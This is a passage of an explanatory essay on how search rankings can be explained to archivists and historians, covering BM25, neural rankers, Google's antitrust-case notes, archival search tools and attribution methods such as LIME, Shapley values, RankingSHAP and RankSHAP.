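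The models also change. Google retrains RankBrain regularly because otherwise it would lack information about new events. When an archive's supplier replaces a dual encoder, every vector in the collection changes. Suppose the new version gives letter B the vector (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) and letter C the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), while the query's vector stays the same. B now scores 0.78 and C 0.71, so B overtakes C although nobody has edited either letter. BM25 rankings also change when someone adjusts a setting, but the staff can recalculate the scores and explain the change, for example by saying that a lower value of b helped long letters. They can't summarize a change to millions of parameters in this way. A historian may not be able to reproduce last year's search results, and the staff may not be able to explain why.

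### Were keyword systems any clearer?

One could object that keyword search has most of the same problems, because real keyword systems alter both the query and the documents. Many use stemming, which cuts words down to a common form so that "strikes" and "striking" also match "strike". A letter whose writer "harboured a striking dislike" of his cousin would then match both of the historian's words. An engine with automatic query expansion may also have added "dockers" to the query without showing the change. If scanning software misread "strike" as "stnke", a letter can be missing from the results even though the word is legible in the image.

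White's *The end of transparency?* (2022), a chapter from a history of search software for organisations, supports this view even though it mostly defends the older methods. White writes that users of such software could not diagnose a failed search themselves, which is why successful systems had support teams. In a show of hands at a conference in Milan in May 2022, only five of the more than 150 managers of internal company websites in the audience reported that their staff were happy with the search function.

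The objection is right about searchers, who see only a list of titles, but it is much weaker for staff. An archivist with access to the system can look up the stem of "striking", list the words that the expansion added and read the scanned text behind the image. Each step leaves a record in words, and after checking these records the archivist can work through the BM25 scores as before. White likewise says that with BM25, staff can work backwards from poor results to the likely causes and then give particular words more weight, but that this kind of transparency "disappears" with dense vectors and neural networks. This is an experienced observer's judgement and he reports no measurements, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

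Systems with many signals, such as learning-to-rank models, fall between keyword and neural rankings in how easy they are to explain. How easy depends heavily on how engineers combine the signals, and Google is the best-documented case.

### What Google's engineers can see

Two exhibits in the antitrust case are notes of calls with Google engineers: *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) and *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). The note-taker is unnamed. James Allan, the professor who served as Google's expert witness, took part in both calls, along with lawyers from Google's law firm, Williams & Connolly, and staff of the consultancy Cornerstone. The court was then considering whether to make Google share data with competitors, and both documents discuss at length how easily competitors could copy Google's work. The notes are summaries prepared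 for one side of a lawsuit, some passages are blacked out, and neither engineer was under oath. Even so, the notes describe Google's internal tools more specifically than almost any other public source.

According to the January notes, Google combines more than 100 raw signals into a smaller number of top-level signals. Nayak demonstrated an internal debugging screen with the query "james allan umass". The screen showed the system's interpretation of the query, in which "umass" could become "University of Massachusetts", "James" was a first name, and "Allan" might also be spelled "Allen". A table below listed ten results, with each one's score on every top-level signal and its total. An engineer could select any two results and compare them signal by signal, which amounts to a pairwise explanation.

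The comparison is readable because each of Google's top-level signals is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals, and raising a signal always moves a page in the same direction. Suppose two web pages about a harbour strike have only two raw signals, one for text and one for links, with weights of 1 and 0.5. The first page has values of 8 and 2, and the second has 4 and 4. With base-2 logarithms, the first page scores 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the second scores 2 + 1 = 3. The first page is 1 ahead on text and 0.5 behind on links, so it ranks higher by 0.5. Apart from the logarithms, the scores are added up in the same way as in the BM25 table.

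According to Kim's notes, almost all of Google's signals apart from RankBrain and DeepRank are "hand-crafted" so that engineers know what to fix when something breaks. The engineers typically take a simple curve such as the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−a(x − m))), which turns a raw value x into a number between 0 and 1, and then work out where the threshold m should be. "Hand-crafted" is slightly generous, since Google fits the curve to data by regression for most signals, but engineers can still plot, question and adjust a curve that has only a few settings.

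The January notes describe one such repair. An early signal compared how often people clicked on a link with how often Google had shown it. Engineers realised that links near the top attract clicks because of their position, so the signal was reinforcing the existing order. One of them wrote a version that corrected for position. The problem would have been harder to find if the signal had been one unnamed part of a large network.

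Kim's notes also contrast Google with Microsoft, whose systems supposedly rely so heavily on machine learning that engineers have trouble knowing where to fix them. This shouldn't count as evidence about Bing, because it is a rival's opinion in a document prepared for Google's side. Nayak testified in 2023 that he had never worked at Microsoft and that Google "had heard" it used a lot of machine learning.

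Google's engineers have much less insight into their own neural models. The US District Court for the District of Columbia heard that, according to a 2019 Google presentation, the company was not handing ranking over entirely to deep learning because deep learning was "still a black box". Nayak agreed that a full handover would be risky and would make the system very hard to control. When a government lawyer asked what DeepRank, which applies BERT to ranking, had learned about language and the world, Nayak said he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement".

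RankEmbed is a dual encoder, like the one in the harbour strike example. The *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* describes it as extremely fast and good on common queries, but says it can do poorly on rare ones. However, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025) cites Nayak's 2023 testimony in finding that RankEmbed particularly helped Google with rare queries. Both can be true, because RankEmbed adds a few pages to those that the word index retrieves. These additions may help rare queries on average even if a ranking by RankEmbed alone would often be poor. The weakness matters more for archives, because a search for a particular docker or ship is nearly always a rare query.

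Google has also tried to make DeepRank more readable. According to the January notes, engineers could decompose its output into signals resembling the traditional ones, and combining these with the traditional signals gave better results. According to Kim's notes, a system called eDeepRank is meant to make signals from language models more transparent by breaking them into components, but Kim knew little about the details. Neither document explains the method or says how much of DeepRank's output the components account for. If they cover only part of it, the rest would still be opaque, and might be the part that finds letters like C. The idea is promising, but nobody outside Google can judge how well it works.

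The rulings since then have done little to change this. The September opinion ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, but not its models or the signals it derives from that data. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, issued with the final judgment, requires those competitors to requalify every year. In May 2026, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), the judge refused to suspend the judgment during Google's appeal, partly because the data sharing was still months away. That autumn, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports, both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December. Even if the order survives, the data will go to other search companies, and Google's users will still have nothing like the debugging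 screen.

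## What do archivists, historians and other searchers need to know about a ranking?

A screen like the one Google's engineers use would let a historian compare any two results, but historians tend to worry more about the letters they never see than about why one letter ranks above another. They also want to know where a letter came from and what was filed next to it, which they can't learn from a score computed from the letter's text.

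### What an archive knows about a letter

Archivists usually describe records in whole groups, such as everything one office produced, and seldom one by one. They do this in a document called a finding aid, which works down from the group to its series and files. Furner and Gilliland (2015) explain in *Archival IR* that archivists care more about a record as evidence of what someone did than as a source of information on a subject. Archivists arrange records by two principles. Provenance means keeping one creator's records together and apart from everyone else's, and original order means leaving them in the sequence in which the creator kept them.

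Suppose the harbour master's file contains a telegram asking whether to send for troops, followed by a note, letter E, reading only "Agreed. Thursday at the latest." The note may be the most important document on the strike, but a reader needs the telegram to know what was agreed. A neural ranker that scores each text separately would rank the note very low for "harbour strike". BM25 would not find it either, so this problem is older than neural ranking. Hindi (2026), in *As AI changes archivists' work, U-M is helping guide the future*, quotes Julia Corrin, the university archivist at Carnegie Mellon, who calls the placement of two documents near each other "in and of itself a carrier of information". Systems that cut documents into passages lose even more context, because they separate a sentence from the rest of its letter.

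Many records have no searchable text. Jesse Johnston of the University of Michigan told Hindi that a researcher may find a box of correspondence covering ten years and not know until they open it whether it holds letters, photographs or telegrams. Most archival material is not digitised, so a letter can be missing from the results because nobody has scanned it. An explanation of the ranking would not reveal this.

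### What historians asked for

The most detailed evidence on historians' needs comes from *CLIOQUERY* (Handler, Mahyar and O'Connor, 2021), a paper about designing a search tool for newspaper archives. The researchers reviewed six earlier studies, which had surveyed or interviewed 1,002 historians in total. They also held five interviews with historians and archivists, who commented on early versions of the tool. The interview findings were largely consistent with the earlier studies.

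In one of the earlier studies, 70% of 278 respondents said they would rather spend time filtering out irrelevant material than risk missing something relevant in a narrower search. These respondents preferred recall (the share of relevant documents that a search finds) to precision (the share of the documents found that are relevant). An archivist told Handler and colleagues that the biggest fear was missing something crucial "because I never looked".

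Not everyone thought completeness was possible. A historian in an earlier study never expected to read every record and was always setting priorities, and one interviewee said every project has limited time and money. These historians already rank documents themselves, but unlike with a model's ranking, they know why they put one box before another.

The interviewees also wanted context, such as who wrote an article and where it appeared in the newspaper. They wanted to search by date, see how the use of a word changed over time, and distinguish the content of a source from a computer's interpretation of it. One described software that was "trying to decide or curate for me" as a red flag.

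The more text a search tool shows around each mention of a word, the fewer mentions a person has time to read. Handler and colleagues built ClioQuery to give readers both context and a complete set of mentions. It finds every document that contains the search word and lists them by date, without ranking them. Under each headline it shows a shortened sentence containing the word, and the user can expand the entry to see every other mention in that document. Clicking on a sentence opens the full article beside the list with the sentence highlighted. The tool also keeps track of which articles the user has opened. In one search for articles mentioning both "Reagan" and "Duarte", the full articles came to 222,544 tokens and the shortened sentences to 28,859, a reduction of 87%.

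In a test with 121 participants recruited online, those who used ClioQuery correctly answered significantly more questions about the material than those who used ordinary keyword search. ClioQuery also shortened the sentences and highlighted them in the articles, so the test doesn't show whether removing the ranking helped.

The design is limited because it assumes that a historian can look through every result. This is realistic for some projects, such as the published studies Handler and colleagues cite, which were based on about 500 and 605 documents. The design also matches exact words, so it would miss letter C, as BM25 would.

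One interviewee said that in practice historians do trust ranked results, and that many may not realise the ranking affects their conclusions. This is one person's impression, but if she is right, interviews will understate the need for explanations, because people don't ask about an influence they haven't noticed. Five interviews are also a small basis for a design, and the interviewees were commenting on a tool for finding mentions of a word. Historians who start from a theme might have asked for something else.

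### Objections to the search box

In *Negotiating the born-digital* (2019), Winters and Prescott object to search boxes in general, whatever method ranks the results. They write about records created on a computer, such as emails and websites. One of their examples is the 91,000 US military records from Afghanistan that WikiLeaks released in 2010. Journalists at *The Guardian* loaded the records into Excel and immediately searched for "Osama bin Laden", with little success. They later discovered that Excel had cut off the import after 66,000 records, so their first searches had missed about 25,000, and nothing in the results had shown this.

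The larger complaint is that search encourages people to look for what they already expect to find. A big enough collection will contain some document to support almost any theory. The archive of George W. Bush's presidency holds over 200 million emails, and a historian who searches it for "Iraq" will get far more results than anyone could read, and so will read whatever comes first. A neural ranker may strengthen this bias, because it ranks texts higher when they are closer in meaning to the query. If a historian searches for "violent harbour strike", letters describing violence will probably come first, and the strike may look more violent than it was.

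Winters and Prescott would prefer researchers to start from the structure of an archive and the links between its records. In an email archive, for instance, researchers could map who wrote to whom and who received copies. A historian who followed the harbour master's correspondence could well come across letter E, which no search for "harbour strike" would find. But a map of correspondents shows little of what they discussed. Winters and Prescott acknowledge that researchers would need to combine it with some analysis of the contents, which would again involve software selecting what people read.

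The historian Jo Guldi accepts that scholars will search with algorithms and asks them to do it more carefully. Guldi (2018), in *Critical Search*, introduced the approach with a search for the history of eviction in nineteenth-century Britain. Guldi (2023), in *Critical Search*, a book chapter with the same main title, divides it into three steps that the researcher repeats:

- **Seeding** means asking many questions about the data and the method, and using them to set up the search. The historian of the dock strike might try "strike", "walkout" and "lockout" with both a keyword and a neural ranker.
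- **Broad winnowing** means going through the results to separate solid findings from weak ones. A letter that appears under only one ranker would deserve a second look.
- **Guided reading** means turning to the texts themselves, which in an archive would include the other papers in the file.

Guldi wants to avoid cherry-picking, and she expects the process to yield several partial pictures of the past instead of a single true one. In 2026, *Why a Working Paper Series on Critical Search Now*, from the new series Working Papers in Critical Search, took up the idea again. It defines critical search as "interrogating how knowledge is retrieved, ranked, and assembled", and calls it newly urgent because universities are struggling to audit AI systems. A historian can compare two rankers without understanding either, but only if the archive offers both and lets its users choose, and most search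 pages offer a single ranking.

### Assistants that answer questions

Some archives and libraries now have assistants that write an answer instead of listing records. The archives of the European Parliament offer Archibot, which uses Anthropic's Claude, and the National Library of Luxembourg has an assistant called Chat. These systems first retrieve documents that seem relevant to the question, and a language model then uses them to write an answer with references. In 2024, Archibot used at most ten documents for each answer. It chose them from 75,000 quality-checked files, about 5% of the 1.5 million then available.

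The ranking still determines what the user learns, but the user no longer sees it. Suppose the harbour master's letters fill the first ten places for the question "Why did the dockers strike?" An answer based on those ten would be a confident summary of the employer's version of events. The dockers' own letters, in 11th and 12th place, would not affect it, whereas someone looking at a list could have scrolled down to them. *So how do we balance all of these needs?* (Cushing and Osti, 2022) reports a similar worry from a participant in its focus groups. She pointed out that 85% of the population were missing from the archive, and asked whether an answer would give people the voices of those in charge or the voices of the people.

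The way archives present these tools can hide how much selection lies behind an answer. Officials decided what to write down, archivists decided what to keep, someone chose what to scan, and a ranking model picked ten documents. Yet the Parliament's page invites visitors to "Ask the EP Archives", as if the answers came straight from the records, and one commenter on LinkedIn welcomed a history that nobody had filtered. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different days, and a historian can't cite an answer as a stable result.

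Warnings that the assistant may make mistakes are of limited use, since people who need to ask a question often can't recognise a wrong answer. It would help more to label the output as a synthesis of ten documents and say which part of the archive they came from. Assistants can still be valuable for finding records, especially those that share a theme but no keywords. They become a problem when people use the same search box to find sources and to get interpretations of them, and can't tell which they are getting.

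### The case for ranking by meaning

Historians who fear missing relevant documents have a good reason to want neural search. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 10,000 letters concern the dock strike and 25 of those contain the word "strike". A historian who reads all 150 letters with that word will find 25 of the 40, or 63%. The first 150 results from a neural ranker might include 35 of the 40, or 88%. The neural list would contain more relevant letters, but only the keyword list is complete according to a rule that anyone can state. A historian with enough time should read both lists, which together hold at most 300 letters.

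Old records make exact matching harder. Furner and Gilliland point to archaic, technical and idiosyncratic language, and to names that vary with period and culture. They report that in the few studies on the subject, different archivists were very unlikely to give the same records the same subject terms, so a searcher can't rely on guessing the right heading. Winters and Prescott add that the scanned text of early newspapers is full of errors. A neural ranker can help with unfamiliar vocabulary, though perhaps less with old spellings.

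There is some evidence against the archival principles as aids to finding records. Furner and Gilliland describe experiments by Junte Zhang at the University of Amsterdam, who used finding aids and search logs from the Dutch national archives. Zhang compared a list of individual entries ranked by relevance with a display that grouped entries under their finding aids. Grouping worked better than the ranked list, but an ordinary full-text search that ignored the structure of the finding aids did markedly better than both. In another test, ranking by relevance usually beat original order. Furner and Gilliland call the full-text result "potentially damning" and note that archivists had previously only assumed that both principles were beneficial. However, the experiments measured how well people could find relevant entries, not whether they understood the records afterwards, and a reader who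 found Letter E still could not understand it without the telegram.

*Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 53 publications, found that a common use of AI was to complement provenance and original order with access through the contents of records. Some archivists also see AI as a way to reach new people. Meghan Courtney of the Bentley Historical Library in Michigan told Hindi that if generative AI is what gets someone interested in visiting an archive, "then great". She expects archivists to keep explaining how archives are organised, because AI tools don't always interpret it correctly.

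### Is transparency the right thing to ask for?

In *Can Semantic Search be more interpretable?*, the librarian Aaron Tay is puzzled by colleagues who reject neural search because its ranking method is not public, since librarians have long used Google Scholar, whose method is not public either. The method of PubMed, the medical literature database, is known. It selects articles by Boolean matching, sorts them with BM25 and reorders the top 500 with a model trained on users' clicks. But Tay doubts that knowing this enables a librarian to explain a particular list of results.

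This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't make the request unreasonable. An archivist who installs a neural ranker has chosen how people will find the archive's own records and should expect questions about it, whereas a librarian who recommends Google Scholar is not responsible for how it works.

Tay sees a different problem with neural search. In a database that selects articles by Boolean matching, a user who distrusts the ranking can often download every match and ignore the order. A dual encoder doesn't produce a complete set of matches, so the user can't do this. Publishing the algorithm would not help, because the result would still not be interpretable. Tay overstates the difficulty in writing that not even a leading expert could say why a dual encoder ranks a document high or low, since researchers have methods for estimating which words mattered.

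Tay also raises the need to predict results, which discussions of explanation often overlook. After a search, some neural rankers, including ColBERT and SPLADE, let people inspect which words matched, but nobody can say beforehand which words SPLADE will add to the query. This matters most for systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find all the studies on a question and set out their search rules in advance. With a Boolean query, they can state exactly what will count as a match. Tay leaves open whether an explanation after the search would be enough for these researchers.

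### Three kinds of searcher

In Zhang's experiments, the same type of system worked best for experienced and inexperienced users, so different groups may not need different rankings, although they do need different explanations.

An ordinary user mostly needs to decide whether to open a document and what to try next. Cushing and Osti cite earlier work identifying family historians as the largest group of archive users, and Furner and Gilliland report that people searching archives tend to find names more useful than general subjects. Someone looking for a docker called Thomas Keogh needs to know whether a letter contains his name or is only about dockers. Highlighting the matching words would make this clear at a glance. If the name appears nowhere, a plain message saying so would be more useful than a page of similar letters. The user also needs to know that the search does not cover most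 of the archive's boxes.

A scholar who claims that "the dockers never asked for shorter hours" has to justify the search to other people. To do so, the scholar needs to know which records the system searched, which version of the ranking model it used, where it cut off the list and whether someone else could repeat the search. Explaining why letter A came first adds almost nothing to this. Claims about absence are especially difficult because a dual encoder always returns results, even when no record is relevant. An exact search can show that a word does not occur, provided the transcriptions are accurate, but the dockers may have written "knocking off early" instead. The scholar should therefore report several searches by both methods and state how far down each list they read.

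A curator is responsible for every search, including those by people who leave without complaining, so needs to see patterns across many results. Suppose the port office typed its letters and the dockers wrote theirs by hand with irregular spelling. If the ranker consistently ranks the typed letters higher, the dockers as a group will appear lower in the results, even though the explanation of any single score may look reasonable. Corrin raised a similar concern with Hindi, that AI tools might favour whatever is easiest for a language model to process.

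Curators may have to look for such patterns without much help from suppliers. Cushing and Osti's focus groups involved 16 volunteers, all archive and digital preservation professionals, and much of the discussion was about describing photographs, so the findings are weak evidence of how common any view is. But one participant's library was testing two AI tools for literature reviews, and the staff could not work out how the tools judged relevance or get a full list of the sources they searched. The participant called this "almost a trade secret". The library tested the tools repeatedly before offering them to researchers. An archive could do the same with searches where staff already know the important records, including a few like letter E, and repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model. The tests would show which records had become hard to find, and staff could ask the supplier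 why.

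## Which words or features produced this ranking?

An archivist who notices that letter C has slipped down the results can investigate without the supplier's help if they can run the ranking model. They can delete a word from the letter, search again and see what changes. Most methods of explaining a ranking automate this experiment. They alter the input many times, record what happens to the score or the order, and calculate a number for each word's share in the outcome. The result is called a feature attribution. The features can also be other inputs to the ranker, such as a document's length or the number of pages that link to it.

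An attribution is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model is finished. Many of these methods need only the model's output, so they work even if the supplier keeps the model secret. But somebody has to decide what replaces a deleted word, which outcome to measure, and how to divide the credit between words that work together. Different decisions can produce quite different explanations of the same ranking.

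### Deleting words and fitting a simple model

Occlusion, one of the simplest methods that Saha and colleagues describe, removes a feature and measures how far the output falls. In the earlier cross-encoder example, occlusion would make both "dockers" and "port" look minor, because deleting either one alone lowered letter C's probability by at most 0.10. Deleting both lowered it from 0.80 to 0.15, so a better method has to delete words in combination.

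LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of a text, deletes random words from each and records the model's output for every copy. It then fits a surrogate, a simple model that adds up one weight per word, to match the recorded outputs as closely as possible. The weights explain how the complex model treats this text and slight variations of it, but may be wrong for any other text.

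LIME was designed for classifiers, which output the probability that a text belongs to a class. A ranker's score usually isn't a probability, so it has to be converted before LIME can use it. Singh's search system EXS offers three conversions. The simplest is a yes-or-no label, which is 1 if the altered document still scores above the document in position k and 0 otherwise. The score-based conversion divides the altered document's score by the score of the top result. The rank-based conversion is 1 − rank / k, or 0 if the altered document falls out of the top k.

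These conversions can give different results for the same deletion. The dual encoder in the earlier example scored letter A at 0.92, C at 0.85, B at 0.64 and D at 0.50. Suppose that k is 3, and that C's score falls to 0.70 without "dockers" and to 0.45 without both "dockers" and "port".

| Letter C | Score | In the top 3? | Score-based | Rank-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.85 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
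| Without "dockers" | 0.70 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Without either | 0.45 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

Deleting "dockers" lowers C's value by 0.16 under the score-based conversion but doesn't change it under the other two, because C stays in second place. The score-based conversion has its own weakness, since adding 10 to every score would shrink this drop to 0.01 without changing the ranking.

EXS fits its surrogate to 2,000 altered copies of a document and shows the word weights as a bar chart. Singh tried it on a news search for "rail strikes" ranked by DRMM, the early matching network. The words "unrest" and "walkouts" counted in favour of the top article, and "jimmy" counted against it. To explain why one article ranked above another, EXS sets k to the position of the lower one. In this search, the deciding words were "railway" and "union". To show which meaning of the query the ranking reflects,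 EXS adds up the weights from all the top results. For "rail strikes", the words "transport" and "union" stood out, which suggests that DRMM's ranking reflected the intended meaning.

A historian could use such a chart, for instance by adding "walkouts" to the search. "Jimmy" is harder to interpret. It could be a real quirk of DRMM or an accident of which words LIME deleted, and the chart doesn't show which. Singh gives examples but no measurement of how often the charts are right. LIRME, which Manisha Verma and Debasis Ganguly published in 2019, adapts LIME to single documents in a similar way.

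### Compared with what?

An attribution always compares the real document with something else. LIME compares it with copies that have some words removed. DeepSHAP compares it with a reference input. It runs the network on both, compares the values inside the network, and passes the differences back layer by layer until each word has a share of the difference in score. For images, researchers often use a plain black picture as the reference, but there is no obvious equivalent for documents.

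Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, tried five references:

- tokens that the ranker doesn't know
- words that are common throughout the collection
- words that are unlikely to occur in good results for the query
- a random document from outside the top 1,000 results
- a random document from the bottom of the top 1,000

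They explained the top three news articles for each of 50 difficult queries, using DRMM and two other neural rankers. In most cases, the explanations from two different references overlapped by less than 50%. Overlap here is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two lists together, so two lists of ten words overlap by only 43% even when they share six. The disagreement can still be severe. One article retrieved for the query "cult lifestyles" was about clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university. With unknown tokens as the reference, the top ten words for DRMM included "fraternities" and "degenerate". With a document from the bottom of the results as the reference, they included "university", "activists" and "troubles", and the two lists shared only the word "cult".

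Some of this disagreement is legitimate because each reference gives a different comparison. Letter C stands out for "dockers" and "port" when compared with a letter about the price of butter, and for "downed tools" when compared with other letters about the port. Both explanations are correct, but if a search page lists the words without naming the comparison, the reader has to guess which one was used. Integrated gradients, another method in the survey by Saha and colleagues, has the same difficulty because its result depends on the choice of baseline. The method moves in small steps from the baseline to the real input, averages how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change.

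Nobody knows the correct explanation of a neural score, so Fernando and colleagues tested DeepSHAP by using LIME's words as a stand-in. LIME's surrogate was over 90% accurate on altered documents for all three rankers. With the best reference for each ranker, DeepSHAP's top 50 words contained 89% of LIME's top ten for DRMM but only 64% for PACRR-DRMM. No reference was best for every ranker. The test was lenient, since a reader would look at perhaps ten words rather than 50, and both methods could be wrong even if they agreed completely.

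### Dividing the credit

DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of Shapley values, which come from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In an explanation, the words are the team and the model's output is the winnings. The credit for word i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of words that doesn't contain i. Here n is the number of words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the value when only the words in S are present. The rule for calculating v is called the value function. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. The second bracket is how much the value changes when word i is added to the words in S. The formula therefore gives the average change in value when word i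 is added, if the words are added one at a time in every possible order.

Suppose a document's value is 0 with neither "harbour" nor "strike", 0.4 with "harbour" alone, 0.2 with "strike" alone and 1 with both.

| Order of arrival | Added by "harbour" | Added by "strike" |
|---|---|---|
| "harbour", then "strike" | 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| "strike", then "harbour" | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

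The credits add up to 1, the whole gain from having both words. The two words are worth 0.4 more together than the sum of their separate values, and the formula splits this extra 0.4 equally between them.

For letter C, the same calculation gives "dockers" 0.335, halfway between the 0.57 it adds when "port" is absent and the 0.10 it adds when "port" is present. "Port" gets 0.315, and the two credits add up to the fall from 0.80 to 0.15. This is much better than occlusion, which made both words look minor, but the credits don't show that either word is nearly enough on its own. Likewise, a model that always added 0.6 for "harbour" and 0.4 for "strike" would get the same credits as the model in the table, even though its two words contribute independently.

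Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A letter with 20 different words has 1,048,576 subsets of words, and each additional word doubles the number. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. In practice, software samples only some of the subsets, so the published credits are usually estimates.

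### Explaining a whole list

A method that explains one score at a time can mislead someone who wants to understand a ranking. If all the top letters contain "harbour", the word may raise every score without explaining why one letter ranks above another.

RankLIME extends LIME to ranked lists. It alters the documents, has the ranker sort them again, and fits a surrogate model to the resulting order, with a penalty that pushes the surrogate to order the documents as the ranker does. When altering the documents, it accounts for features that tend to occur together, which should make the altered versions more realistic. It can give each feature a separate weight in each document. For ten documents with 46 features each, that produces 460 weights, which someone still has to combine into an explanation of the list.

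*RankingSHAP* (2025) gives each feature one score for the whole ranked list. It replaces the values of the same features in every document at once with values from other data, then ranks the documents again. It compares the new order with the original using Kendall's tau, which is the share of document pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. Four documents make six pairs, so if one pair swaps, tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The Shapley formula divides the changes in tau among the features.

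The method's inventors demonstrated it on a deliberately biased ranker of job candidates. The ranker adds up experience, skills and grades, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate fails the job requirements, but it makes an exception for graduates of one favoured university. These are the scores for one of the test searches:

| Candidate | Total | Meets requirements? | University | Final score |
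|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | No | Favoured | 2.27 |
| 2 | 2.18 | Yes | Ordinary | 2.18 |
| 3 | 1.67 | Yes | Ordinary | 1.67 |
| 4 | 2.13 | No | Ordinary | 0.21 |

In one job candidate search, an unqualified candidate ranked first. RankingSHAP, which explains the order of the whole list, gave high importance to the university and little to the job requirements. Ordinary SHAP values, which explain each candidate's score separately, also revealed this bias, but they failed on another search in which every candidate was qualified. The requirements strongly affected each score in that search but not the order, and only RankingSHAP gave them almost no importance.

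The ranker also multiplies the scores of graduates from another university by 0.7. A candidate from that university with a total of 2.27 scores 1.59 and drops to third place in a list like the one above. Only RankingSHAP gave the university more credit here than in an ordinary search. But high credit doesn't prove bias. The university's credit also rose when candidates came from countries with different grading scales, because the meaning of a grade then depended on the university. Someone still has to examine the unusual searches to find out which explanation applies.

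Curators could use this approach to look for the patterns described earlier, such as a ranker favouring typed letters over handwritten ones. They would compare attributions across many searches and investigate those in which document length or irregular spelling received unexpected credit. This is easier with a learning-to-rank model, which has named features, than with a neural ranker that receives only text.

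RankingSHAP also did well on real learning-to-rank data. On a dataset with 46 features, its error in ordering the three most important ones was 0.1 places, compared with 1.2 for a version of RankLIME and 2.7 for SHAP values averaged over the top documents. However, the researchers' correct answers were also Shapley values based on Kendall's tau, estimated from a much larger sample. RankLIME used tau in this test too, but it doesn't estimate Shapley values. The test therefore shows that a quick estimate comes close to a slow one, but not that tau is the right thing to measure.

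### RankSHAP and its axioms

Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2025), in *RankSHAP*, start from the problem that attributions for the same ranking often correlate weakly or contradict each other. Their preprint, *RankSHAP* (2024), reports that extensions of popular methods for classification and regression do not work well for ranking. Their answer is to state axioms, rules that any acceptable method should obey, and to derive a method from them. The four axioms are ranking versions of well-known rules for Shapley values:

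- **Rank-Efficiency:** the credits add up to the total value they are meant to explain.
- **Rank-Missingness:** a feature that contributes nothing gets no credit.
- **Rank-Symmetry:** two features that always contribute the same amount get the same credit.
- **Rank-Monotonicity:** if a feature's contributions are at least as large in one case as in another, its credit is at least as large too.

The value in all four is nDCG, which gives most weight to the top of the list. RankSHAP hides words, ranks the documents again and calculates the nDCG of the new list. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the changes in nDCG among the words.

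Chowdhury and colleagues tested the attribution method on MS MARCO and on Robust04, a collection of news articles, with rankers built on the language models BERT, T5 and LLAMA2. They also ran a user study to see whether the attributions matched human intuition. The study tested whether the attributions were plausible, not whether they were faithful to the ranker. If a ranker favoured letters because they contained "Thursday", a faithful attribution would list "Thursday", and most people would find that odd.

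### How much depends on the value function?

RankingSHAP and RankSHAP use the same formula for dividing credit but measure different things. Suppose, for example, that a ranker puts three letters in the order A, B, C, while a historian would give A a grade of 3, C a 2 and B a 1. Hiding "harbour" or "strike" in all three letters changes the order as shown below. The column "nDCG, ranker's grades" takes the ranker's original order as correct, with grades of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

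| Words left in the letters | Order | Kendall's tau | nDCG, ranker's grades | nDCG, historian's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | C, B, A | −1 | 0.790 | 0.867 |
| "harbour" only | A, C, B | 0.33 | 0.972 | 1 |
| "strike" only | B, A, C | 0.33 | 0.923 | 0.817 |
| Both | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0.972 |

The Shapley formula then gives these credits:

| Word | Kendall's tau | nDCG, ranker's grades | nDCG, historian's grades |
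|---|---|---|---|
| "harbour" | 1.00 | 0.130 | 0.144 |
| "strike" | 1.00 | 0.080 | −0.039 |

"Strike" is as important as "harbour" by Kendall's tau, clearly less important by the ranker's own grades, and slightly harmful by the historian's. The ranker, the letters and the formula are the same in every column. Kendall's tau weights all pairs equally, whereas nDCG gives the most weight to the top of the list, where "harbour" keeps letter A in first place. The historian's grades also measure whether a word helped the ranker produce a good order, and "strike" didn't, because it pushed letter B above letter C.

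*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* likewise reports that the choice of value function substantially affects Shapley attributions in general. It also lists sensitivity to correlated features as one of their weaknesses. This is a serious problem for text, where words like "dockers" and "port" tend to appear together and a letter containing only one of them may be unlike anything the ranker has seen.

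This example also helps to test whether RankingSHAP breaks the Shapley axioms, as *RankSHAP* claims. In the column for Kendall's tau, the credits add up to 2, which is the rise from −1 to 1. The two words contribute equally in every comparison and receive equal credit. A word that never changed the order would always add zero and so receive zero credit. The Shapley formula guarantees these properties for any fixed value function.

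The charge is correct if the axioms are the ranking versions that refer to nDCG, but then it only means that RankingSHAP doesn't use nDCG. If the credits had to add up to the final value of 1 instead of the change of 2, the nDCG credits in the table would also fail, since they add up to 0.210 and 0.105, unless the method defined the value of a list with no words as zero. Both methods may need sampling for long texts, and sampling errors can keep the properties from holding exactly. The choice between the two methods should therefore depend on which value answers the user's question.

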